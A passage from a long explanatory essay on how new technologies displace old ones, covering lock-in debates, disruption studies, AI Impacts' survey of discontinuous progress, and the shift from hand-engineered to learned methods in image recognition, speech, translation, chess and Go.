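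The light-water reactor's head start is well documented, but its inferiority is much harder to establish. Britain spent decades on gas-cooled reactors, and some of its later ones were notoriously late and expensive. The design may have been worse, or Britain may have had too little experience with it. To settle the question, someone would have had to build as many gas-cooled reactors as light-water ones.

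The QWERTY keyboard, the most famous example, has the same difficulty. Paul David argued in 1985 that it survived because typists learned the layout offices already had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it, and that this shut out a better layout August Dvorak had patented in 1936. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. Much of it came from Dvorak himself or from a badly designed Navy study, and a more careful government experiment in the 1950s gave no good reason to retrain typists.

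They also argued more broadly that a clearly better alternative gives someone a chance to profit by helping people switch. In the table, B's owner could pay early buyers to choose it. If nobody had yet bought A, the owner would have to compensate seven buyers, at a total cost of 15.4, before B could win without further payments. If A already had 30 users, the owner would have to compensate 17 buyers, at a total cost of 88.4. The head start makes the switch almost six times as expensive, but the extra value B gave to the next 18 buyers would more than cover the cost.

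This escape works only if someone can collect that extra value and knows the figures in the bottom rows of the table, which are guesses until someone has bought B. Lock-in is therefore most plausible when learning is expensive and nobody owns the alternative, and less plausible when rich companies can fund a new technology through its early years, as chipmakers helped to do for EUV.

*Disruptive Timing*, a recent paper, uses a game-theoretic model of an incumbent firm and an entrant to show how theories of lock-in and displacement can both be right. In the model, a technology improves partly through general scientific progress, which helps every firm, and partly through what a firm learns by selling it. If general progress favors the new technology strongly enough, the new technology must eventually become better. If the difference in general progress is small, the technology that ends up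 ahead depends on which one firms adopt.

Steamships had plenty of outside help, as iron-making and engine-building also served factories and railways. Josephson computing had little and depended on research budgets.

### Thirty-six technologies in seven markets

Macher and Richman report that, in research on major technological change, entrants win most contests with established firms. Much of that research started from incumbents that had failed. Sood and Tellis instead collected every competing technology in a set of markets. Their 2005 paper, which covered 14 technologies, and their later work both found that performance improved in irregular steps and that the performance curves of competing technologies crossed several times or never.

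*Demystifying Disruption* extended the search to 36 technologies in lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, recorded music and painkillers. Sood and Tellis included every technology that reached the market and was based on its own scientific principle, and followed them for about 50 years on average. They counted a *technology disruption* when a new technology outperformed the one that had been best when the newcomer entered the market, and a *firm disruption* when a company using the new technology gained a larger market share than the largest firm using the best-selling technology.

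Of the 36 new technologies, 55% overtook the incumbent technology in performance at some point, but only 22% also displaced the leading firm, about ten years later. Established firms and outsiders were about equally likely to introduce the technologies that started out worse on the main measure. Only 12% of those technologies were cheaper than the incumbent at entry.

These figures are probably the best available base rate, but they don't give the odds for a technology still in the laboratory. The study covers technologies only once they go on sale, so it would omit a project like IBM's Josephson computer. It can also miss late successes, because its lighting data end in 2000, before light-emitting diodes had overtaken any other technology. They have since replaced incandescent bulbs in most ordinary uses.

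Sood and Tellis then estimated how a technology's characteristics affected its chance of causing a disruption in any given year. A lower price at entry raised the chance, while coming from an outsider reduced it. Contrary to Christensen's theory, starting out worse on the main measure also reduced the chance, at least for firm disruption. The published abstract repeats this conclusion.

The evidence for it is thin. The percentages in the working paper imply eight firm disruptions. Five came from the 17 technologies that started out worse, a rate of 29%, and three from the 19 that started out better, a rate of 16%. The raw comparison favors Christensen, and it reverses only after statistical adjustment. Such a reversal can be legitimate, for instance if the two groups differed in price or in how fast they improved. But with eight events and six explanatory variables, reclassifying one or two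 cases could easily change the result.

The test also leaves out Christensen's own example. Sood and Tellis treat all magnetic storage as one technology, so an 8-inch drive displacing a 14-inch one does not count. They acknowledge that their results apply only to technologies based on different scientific principles. The study is therefore a weaker refutation of Christensen than it first appears, but it is more relevant than the disk-drive history to contests between such technologies.

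### Missing complements and room to improve

Adner and Kapoor (2016) asked the narrower question of why some substitutions take a few years and others take decades. They studied ten lithography technologies introduced over about forty years and interviewed about thirty people in the industry. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that all ten performed better than the existing equipment when they appeared, sometimes three or four times better. Performance explained only a small part of the difference in how quickly chipmakers adopted them.

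In their explanation, a newcomer spreads slowly if its complements are missing, which Kapoor compares to an excellent camera for which nobody makes good enough film. A newcomer also spreads slowly if the old technology can still improve, whether through its own components or its complements. Combining these two conditions gives four cases. The examples in the table are illustrations, and only the cars come from Kapoor.

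| | Incumbent has little room to improve | Incumbent has a lot of room to improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer's complements are ready** | Fast replacement: IBM's transistor 7090 and tube-based 709 | Long coexistence: hybrid and gasoline cars |
| **Newcomer's complements are missing** | A long wait, then replacement: EUV and optical lithography | Slowest, or never: X-ray and optical lithography |

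The framework fits the different outcomes of X-ray and EUV lithography. Both needed new masks, resists and light sources, but only EUV competed with an incumbent that had nearly stopped improving. The framework also suggests that the same new technology could fail in one decade and succeed in another without improving.

Manufacturers can sometimes create that room to improve. *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies* followed carburetor makers from 1979 to 1992, as carmakers were switching to electronic fuel injection. Some firms improved the carburetor, and others combined it with parts of the new system, as INSEAD Knowledge describes. Both approaches raised performance, delayed the switch and helped many of the firms survive, but fuel injection eventually replaced the carburetor. Adner and Snow (2010), in *Old technology responses to new technology threats*, distinguish this kind of race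 from a retreat, in which a firm moves the old technology to customers who still prefer it. Tube makers raced with the nuvistor and retreated to guitar amplifiers.

A ten-year delay may be worth a great deal to an incumbent firm, but it affects which technology reaches a goal first only if the effort produces the extra performance needed to reach that goal.

Adner and Kapoor's framework is difficult to use for forecasting because it requires judging how much the incumbent can still improve. Kapoor could see in hindsight that optical lithography had room to improve, but experts who tried to calculate that room in 1980 got it badly wrong. Missing complements are easier to identify beforehand, since an engineer can list what a machine needs and check whether anybody sells it. All ten cases also come from one industry, where a few expert customers buy equipment costing millions, and buyers of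 cars or radios may behave differently.

### A search for sudden jumps

In the logistic example, the rate of progress jumps when the newcomer takes the lead, but the level of performance does not. The best available performance rises by about 0.7 a year just before the crossing, on the incumbent's nearly flat curve, and by about 20 a year just after it, on the newcomer's. Someone tracking only the best available performance would get no warning of the change.

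AI Impacts, which studies how artificial intelligence may develop, wanted to know how often technologies improve abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for past cases and measured how many years ahead of the previous trend each new record came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early.

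*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 trends, or 38 by the final count. Ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous path. Another 53 produced smaller jumps, or jumps in trends too irregular to be sure about. Nearly a third of the trends had at least one of the large, clear jumps. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain such jumps, so that share is an upper limit for technology in general. Neither of the two AI trends, image recognition and chess, had a jump of even ten years.

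A jump in a record does not mean that one technology displaced another. Four of the ten jumps came mostly from building very large versions of things people already built: an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship Great Eastern, the George Washington Bridge and a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. No one built a larger ship for about forty years.

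The other six involved something newer: two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor. Even in these cases, the size of the jump depends on the measure. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The cable stopped working after roughly a month, and the next successful one came eight years later.

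The flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' airplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, which airplanes did not reach until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so the record for crossing the Atlantic reflected sixteen years of improvement in airplane speed all at once. Most passengers continued to cross by ship for decades, because the record flight did not make air travel cheap or comfortable.

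Changes in the rate of progress may matter more than the jumps. Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the ceramic superconductor of 1987, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. She describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. One would expect it if many of the jumps came from new technologies that improve faster than the old ones. If it holds, a sudden record would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

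### What forecasters could have known

The intercontinental missile of 1957 was unusually predictable. It coasts for most of its flight, so it must leave the ground fast enough to reach its target. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the most efficient angle covers a distance R at a ground speed of

√(g × R / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing this gives about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record before then flew at 288. Any ballistic missile with enough range would therefore break the speed record by a factor of more than twenty. As Grace points out, anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than airplanes could have predicted the jump.

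Forecasters could do this because they knew which threshold the rocket had to pass and could measure its progress toward it. They did not need to know precisely how fast airplanes could ultimately go, since no airplane was close to 7,000 knots. Most contests between technologies are closer and have no such threshold.

Sood and Tellis made the most systematic attempt at prediction. They refitted their model 36 times, each time leaving out one technology and using the other 35 to predict whether and when it would cause a disruption. They report good accuracy, with average errors between 0.6 and 6.1 years. Two false alarms, for impact printers and incandescent lighting, caused much of the larger error. This is a better test than checking how well a model fits the data it was built on, but it is easier than real forecasting because the 35 remaining technologies include the missing one's direct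 rivals, and Sood and Tellis chose the model's cutoff for declaring a disruption to balance its errors.

Price at entry can be observed in advance, but anyone relying on it would have dismissed the transistor. The trend in prices would have been more useful, since transistors were quickly getting cheaper and tubes were not. Paying customers are also visible early, but they show only that a new technology can survive, not that it will displace the old one. Transistors had such customers in hearing aids in 1955, and gallium arsenide chips were in a similar position in radio equipment thirty years later, but only transistors went on to take over computing.

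Industry forecasts have a poor record even over short periods. Kapoor found that lithography roadmaps regularly expected new technologies to reach the mainstream in three to five years. More often than not they took twice as long, and many never arrived. A missing complement is a good reason to push back the forecast date, but it does not show whether the new technology will eventually displace the old one. That usually depends on how much further the old technology can improve, which disk-drive makers disagreed about even when they were all using the same kind of head.

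## Learned features against hand-engineered ones, 1989 to 2016

Computer vision researchers changed their main method in about two years, far faster than shipowners or electronics makers had changed theirs. Until 2012, the best programs for naming objects in photographs relied on *hand-engineered features*, which are image measurements designed by people. By 2014, nearly all the leading programs used neural networks that learned their own features from examples. Such networks had recognized handwritten digits since 1989, but for more than twenty years they had little success with ordinary photographs.

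### The recognition pipeline around 2010

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each color at each point. Dimming the light or moving the camera changes almost all of the numbers, even though the objects stay the same. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the traditional solution, in which a fixed *feature extractor*, mostly designed by hand, turns the image into a shorter list of numbers that vary less. A general-purpose *classifier* then learns from labeled examples which lists go with which objects.

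The best-known feature was SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. It describes a small patch of an image by its edges. At each pixel, the program finds the direction in which brightness changes fastest, and how fast. It divides the patch into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and adds up the strength of the changes in each cell, separately for eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Rescaling these numbers removes most of the effect of contrast, and because they are totals for whole cells, they change little when an edge moves a pixel or two. HOG, published in 2005 for detecting pedestrians, used similar totals on a regular grid covering the whole figure.

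A photograph contains thousands of patches, so the next steps condense them. In a simple version, the program assigns each patch to one of 1,000 standard types, which it found beforehand by grouping patches from many images. *Pooling* then counts the patches of each type in the whole picture and in each quarter of it, giving 5,000 counts for a picture of any size. For every category, such as "red fox", the classifier multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. The category with the highest total is its first guess. The system learns only these weights from the labels.

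LeCun and colleagues objected that the accuracy of a system with hand-engineered features depended largely on the designer's skill in choosing them, and that designers had to start again for each new problem.

### How a convolutional network learns its features

A *convolutional network* replaces the designed measurements with small filters whose weights it learns. A filter multiplies each pixel in a patch by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a 3-by-3 filter has weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The total is 0 on a patch of uniform brightness and 3 on a patch whose left column is black (0) and right column is white (1), so the filter detects vertical edges. The network applies the same filter everywhere in the image, producing a map of where that feature occurs. Filters in the next layer work on these maps and can combine edges into corners, and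 later layers can combine corners into parts of objects. Pooling between some layers makes exact positions matter less.

Using the same filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights. The first layer of LeNet-5, the digit reader in the 1998 paper, applied six 5-by-5 filters to an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each filter had 25 weights and one added constant, so the layer had 156 adjustable numbers. If each of its 4,704 outputs had needed its own weight for every pixel, the layer would have had 4.8 million weights.

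The weights start out random, and the network improves them by *backpropagation*. For example, suppose a network has only two weights, one after the other. The input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, which gives 1, and the second weight is 3, so the output is 3. The correct answer is 2, so the output is too high by 1. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by the same amount, because that weight multiplies 1. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by six times the increase, because the input multiplies it by 2 and the second weight multiplies it by 3. The network lowers each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. With a step size of 0.01, the second weight falls from 3 to 2.99 and the first from 0.5 to 0.44, and the output drops to 2.63.

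In general, if E measures the error and η is the step size, each weight w changes by

−η × ∂E/∂w

where ∂E/∂w is the rate at which E rises as w rises. The calculation starts at the output and works backward, reusing the results for each layer in the layer before it. One backward pass therefore gives the rate for every weight. Testing the weights one at a time would require a separate run of the network for each, or 60 million runs per image for the network that won in 2012.

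Backpropagation adjusts every layer of a network, so a classification error during training changes even the filters that detect edges. In the older pipeline, an error could change the classifier's weights but not the hand-designed SIFT features.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs from the internet. Its creators labeled them by paying people online to check them. An annual contest using ImageNet began in 2010, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Each ImageNet picture had only one label, even if it showed several objects, so programs could make five guesses per picture. The *top-5 error* is the share of test images for which all five guesses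 were wrong.

The winning network of 2012, AlexNet, came from the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network of eight layers with 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million weights. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, Nvidia graphics cards sold for playing video games.

AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on ImageNet's full collection of 15 million images. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave 16.4%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the runner-up's. A single network reached 18.2%, eight percentage points below the runner-up, which had also averaged several classifiers.

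The network did not need the second graphics card to beat the best published hand-engineered system. On the 2010 contest's images, that system had a top-5 error of 25.7%, and the full network had 17.0%. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a smaller network trained on a single card had an error only 1.2 points higher than the full network's.

### How fast the field switched

The table gives the winning top-5 errors for entries that used only the contest's own training images.

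| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-engineered features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-engineered features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | Convolutional network | 3.6% |

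Toronto was the only one of six teams to enter a convolutional network in 2012. In 2013, 24 teams took part and the vast majority used one, and in 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. Many specialists in the old method adopted the new one. A group at Oxford, for example, came third in 2012 with SIFT features. Two years later it came second with a 19-layer network, and first in the part of the contest that required programs to locate an object as well as name it.

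Switching to learned features was cheap, whereas a shipowner changing from sail to steam had to buy a ship. Krizhevsky and colleagues had published their code, the graphics cards had gone on sale at about $500 each, and the same labeled images could train either kind of system.

Hand-engineered features lasted a year longer in object detection, where a program has to find every object in a picture. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the winning system in 2013, from Amsterdam, still used hand-engineered color features and added a convolutional network to rescore the results. In 2014 the best score almost doubled, and all the top teams relied heavily on convolutional networks.

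AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives an error rate of 5.1% for the better of the human annotators who tried the task. The task is an odd test of human vision, since its categories include more than a hundred dog breeds, but the error rate provides a fixed goal. If hand-engineered systems had kept improving by 2.4 points a year, as they did from 2010 to 2011, they would have reached 5.1% in about 2020. Convolutional networks passed it in 2015. The best hand-engineered entry of 2012 did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, although the organizers had changed some of the categories. Nobody knows how much more hand-engineered features could have improved, because almost everyone stopped working on them.

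### How large a jump it was

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of AI Impacts' survey of sudden jumps, concludes that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the previous trend. The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 the next year. At the earlier rate, that was nearly four years of progress in one year, which put AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend.

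Cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, so AI Impacts also used the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate. By these measures, AlexNet was four and six years ahead, respectively.

AI Impacts acknowledges that two years of results are a very short trend, and the conclusion is fragile. Drawing the trend through the best hand-engineered entries of 2010 and 2012 instead would show an improvement of only one point a year.

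| Measure of progress | Years early, by the trend from 2010 to 2011 | Years early, by the hand-engineered trend from 2010 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 3 | 10 |
| Logarithm of error | 4 | 13 |
| Reciprocal of error | 6 | 17 |

The second trend is no more reliable than the first, because it also rests on two points and the categories changed between them. But it puts AlexNet around or above the ten-year mark, while the first trend puts it clearly below, so the data are not enough to determine whether the jump was that large.

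The change in the rate of progress is clearer. The winning entry's error rate fell by 9% from 2010 to 2011, and by 29%, 43% and 46% in the three years after AlexNet.

### Why an old method arrived late

Convolutional networks are older than the hand-engineered features they replaced. Kunihiko Fukushima published a layered network of this type in 1980, but he did not train it with backpropagation. Control theorists had described the basic idea of backpropagation in the early 1960s, and it became popular for neural networks in the 1980s. In 1989, ten years before SIFT, Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes.

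Karpathy's *Deep Neural Nets* describes the 1989 network as having about 1,000 neurons and learning from 7,291 small images. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reports an error of 1% after the system had set aside about 9% of the digits as too uncertain. By 1998, a later version was reading millions of bank checks commercially. Check reading was a niche that suited the method well, because digits are small and simple, come in only ten kinds, and are very common.

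Convolutional networks were therefore late only in the sense that they became usable for photographs long after the incumbent did. One reason was a shortage of labeled images. LeCun and colleagues give a rule for how much worse a trained system does on new examples than on the ones it has learned from:

gap = k × (h / P)^α

P is the number of training examples, h measures the complexity of the system, k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. The number of weights is a rough stand-in for h. AlexNet had 50 weights per training image. With PASCAL VOC's 20,000 images, it would have had 3,000 per image, and by this rule the gap would have been 8 to 60 times as wide. Later networks have done far better on new examples than the rule predicts, so these factors should not be taken literally. But Krizhevsky and colleagues found that their network fitted its training images too closely even with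 1.2 million of them. To counter this, they trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and used *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step.

Methods had improved too. Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network and cut its error by about 60% with modern training techniques, using the same images. A simpler formula for the neurons' output was important for AlexNet because it sped up training, by a factor of six in a test on a smaller network.

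### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) blames the long delay mainly on computers. She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Ordinary processors handle instructions largely in sequence and lose time moving data to and from memory. Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, which a machine can do in parallel. Researchers were asking for parallel hardware by the early 1980s, but most specialized AI computers then suited programs based on logic. Chips for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for their development.

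Video game sales funded the development of graphics processors, which happened to solve this problem. Hooker compares a Google project that used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 with a repeat the following year that needed only a few graphics processors. She also thinks the problem is getting worse. *Capsule networks*, a proposed improvement on convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that now dominate AI. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, an alternative to the usual design of language models.

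But graphics processors can't be the whole explanation, because researchers were training neural networks on them several years before 2012, and users of hand-engineered features had them too. The Amsterdam team that won the 2011 contest for locating objects trained its classifier on a graphics processor. Large collections of labeled photographs arrived later than the processors. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. Hardware also isn't entirely a matter of luck. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence its design, and recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available.

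Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that the methods that made better use of computation were bound to win eventually. In his account, building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress levels off, and a more general method overtakes the system by using the growing supply of cheap computation for search or learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In vision, he writes, researchers have discarded SIFT, and modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

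The learned systems still relied on a good deal of human knowledge. Convolution assumes that neighboring pixels belong together and that a feature useful in one part of an image is useful in another. Krizhevsky and colleagues call such assumptions "strong and mostly correct" and count them among the method's advantages. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) likewise credits constraints from the task with greatly improving how well networks handle new examples. ImageNet's labels were also human knowledge. AlexNet's designers built in less detailed knowledge of images than SIFT's designers had, in a form that let the network improve with more data.

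DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how far Sutton's argument extends beyond problems that resemble search and learning. Sutton's examples can't show this, because all of them are tasks on which learning or search eventually worked.

In their essays, Hooker and Sutton agree that computation mattered a great deal. Hooker's is more useful for explaining when learned features overtook hand-engineered ones. By her figures, processor performance rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, and that was not enough to make neural networks competitive on photographs. Both sides had graphics processors, but only the learned methods gained much from them, so Sutton's essay better explains which method won.

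### Speech recognition, one part at a time

Speech recognition had already gone through one such change. Sutton recalls a competition in the 1970s in which statistical systems beat ones built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. The winners used *hidden Markov models*, which represent speech as a series of unseen states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a vowel. The systems used these models to find the series that best explained the recording. By the 2000s, most systems combined them with *Gaussian mixture models*, which estimated how well each short slice of sound fitted each state.

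*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how four research groups replaced the Gaussian mixture models with neural networks but kept the hidden Markov models. The networks still took hand-designed measurements of sound as their input, so they learned less from scratch than AlexNet did.

The usual measure is the *word error rate*, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, the networks cut it from 27.4% to 18.5% when both methods were trained on the same 309 hours of speech. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. Hinton and colleagues also report a drop from 16.0% to 12.3% in Google's voice input. The gain on broadcast news was much smaller, from 18.8% to 17.5%.

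Companies could make this change without rebuilding the rest of a working product, as makers of hybrid car radios had done with transistors. Systems that used one network to turn sound directly into text became competitive only several years later.

### Machine translation, 2014 to 2016

The entrenched translation systems already learned mostly from data. A *phrase-based* system extracted millions of matching phrases from existing translations, then searched for a combination that covered the original sentence and read well. Engineers built and tuned its parts separately, whereas a neural system used one network trained as a whole to translate sentences. Early neural systems used recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word. Transformers later replaced them.

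In 2014 a Google team that included Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, tested a neural system on English-to-French translation. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. A standard phrase-based system scored 33.3, but the best existing system scored 37.0. The field's annual contest, WMT, had only one purely neural entry in 2015.

The change came at the 2016 contest, described in Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*. The University of Edinburgh entered neural systems for four language pairs, in both directions. In seven of the eight directions, human judges ranked its system first or tied for first among those trained only on the contest's data.

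Google announced its own neural system that September. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports roughly 60% fewer translation errors than the company's phrase-based system on several popular language pairs. That figure comes from quality ratings, not error counts. Raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and the new system closed roughly 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators. From Chinese to English, for example, the old system scored 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The test used isolated, simple sentences, so it did not measure how well the systems followed longer texts. Google was judging its own product, but it had built both systems, and it soon replaced the old one in its public service.

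Neural translation took only about two years to go from its first competitive results to overtaking phrase-based translation. It advanced faster because phrase-based researchers had already collected the translated texts it learned from, and work on vision and speech had made training on graphics processors routine.

### What an observer could have known in 2010

The 2010 contest results would have misled anyone who ranked methods by current performance. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology entered a layered model based on the brain's visual system, similar in structure to a convolutional network but not trained by backpropagation. Its error was 54.4%, nearly twice the winner's. That result would have been a reason to dismiss all layered models, and two decades of slow progress on photographs would have seemed to support that conclusion.

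Better signs came from outside the contest. Neural networks were used commercially to read checks. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues used a graphics card to train a large network that set a record on handwritten digits, and a Toronto group had just beaten established methods on a standard test of recognizing speech sounds. Another sign was that both complements neural networks needed had recently arrived. Nvidia had made its graphics processors easier to program for general computing in 2007, and ImageNet appeared in 2009.

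These signs pointed to the right method but were little help in predicting when it would succeed. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues predicted that learning would replace hand-designed features, citing cheaper computation and larger databases. They were right, but it took fourteen years for this to happen on photographs.

An observer would have learned more by training a convolutional network and a SIFT system on a tenth of ImageNet, then on all of it, and comparing how much each improved. The hardware cost about $1,000, a tiny fraction of what IBM had spent on testing Josephson junctions against silicon. Very few people in 2010 could write the code to train so large a network on graphics cards, but a small university group did it within two years.

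## Chess and Go programs, 1997 to 2024

Programs with hand-written knowledge also competed with learned networks in chess and Go, two board games without luck or hidden information. In chess, a program with hand-written rules beat the world champion in 1997, and learned programs took another twenty years to reach that level. In Go, programs without neural networks never reached champion level, and one that used them beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Since each game also has a fixed goal, the two come close to a controlled comparison of the two approaches.

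### How Deep Blue chose its moves

A chess program looks at its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It can't follow most of these lines to the end of the game, so it stops partway and estimates who is ahead with an *evaluation function*. In a hand-written evaluation, people choose features of the position and give each one a weight, and the program adds up the weighted features. Suppose a knight is worth 3 pawns, an exposed king subtracts half a pawn and badly placed pawns subtract 0.3. A player who is a knight ahead but has both weaknesses is then 2.2 pawns ahead.

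The program works backward from these estimates, assuming that each side picks its best move. *Alpha-beta search* reaches the same answer with much less computation. Suppose the program has found a move that leaves White 1 pawn ahead against any reply. If the first reply it checks to a different move leaves White 2 pawns behind, it can skip the other replies to that move, because this one already makes the move worse for White than the earlier one.

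A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking 12 moves ahead, six by each player, means searching 35¹² positions, or more than 3 billion billion. Alpha-beta search needs at best about twice the square root of that number, which is less than 4 billion. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), an account by three of the machine's designers. At that speed, the full search would have taken 850 years and the best possible alpha-beta search half a minute. In practice, Deep Blue looked about 12 moves ahead in three minutes while following some lines much further.

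Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Between the matches, IBM increased the number of special chess chips from 216 to 480, but Campbell and colleagues spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Some of the new features addressed specific weaknesses seen in the Kasparov games or in practice against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. According to a presentation on the chip at the Hot Chips conference, the aim was to include every evaluation term found in chess books.

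Deep Blue's one-point win over six games is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. But programs of the same kind kept improving, and in 2006 one running on an ordinary personal computer beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. Even counting from 2006, these programs reached the goal more than ten years before learned programs did.

Learned evaluations already existed in the 1990s. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists several programs that used them. NeuroChess, from 1995, won 13% of its games against the free program GnuChess. KnightCap reached human master level in 2000, and DeepChess played like a strong grandmaster in 2016. All used alpha-beta search, and none could compete with the best hand-written evaluations, which were much faster. With ideal pruning, each extra move of depth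 multiplies the work by about six, so a program whose evaluation takes ten times as long searches a little over one move less deeply in the same time, and a network had to judge positions well enough to make up for that.

### Why hand-written evaluation failed in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A group of stones is captured when it has no empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves. Even with ideal pruning, a search 12 moves deep would cover nearly 500 trillion positions, which would have taken a machine as fast as Deep Blue about 45 days.

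Evaluating positions was probably the bigger problem. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a reasonable first estimate, but all Go stones are alike. A group's value depends on whether it will survive, and a stone across the board or a fight dozens of moves later can decide that. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for the game. Before 2006, Go programs were weak even on the 9-by-9 beginners' board, where the number of possible moves is much closer to chess.

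*Monte Carlo tree search*, which Rémi Coulom introduced in his program Crazy Stone in 2006, needed no evaluation function. The program plays random moves from a position until the game ends, then checks who won, which is easy in a finished game of Go. The proportion of wins over thousands of these games gives a rough estimate of who is ahead.

The program also uses the results so far to decide which moves to study further. In a common version, it next tries the move with the highest value of

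wins / n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of games that began with that move, N is the total number of games from the position and c is a constant. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves the program has hardly tried. Suppose one move has won 60 of 100 games and another 5 of 10. With c = 1, the first scores 0.82 and the second 1.19, so the program tries the second again even though its win rate is lower.

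Go players measure differences in strength by the *handicap*, the number of stones the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap. In 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a former Japanese champion, with only four stones, and in 2014 it beat another professional, Norimoto Yoda, with the same handicap. By then, no program had beaten a professional in an even game on the full-sized board.

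### AlphaGo

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, kept Monte Carlo tree search and added convolutional networks, which had become the standard method for image recognition a few years earlier. Its program, AlphaGo, used a *policy network*, trained on records of strong players' games, to predict likely moves so that the search could concentrate on a few of them. A *value network* estimated the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo averaged that estimate with the result of a quickly played game, much like those earlier programs used.

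Silver, Huang and colleagues report in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) that AlphaGo's neural networks matched the best Monte Carlo programs without looking ahead. With search, AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four handicap stones, the same handicap with which Crazy Stone had beaten professionals.

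AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. Lee was no longer the top-ranked player, but in 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, who was ranked first, 3–0.

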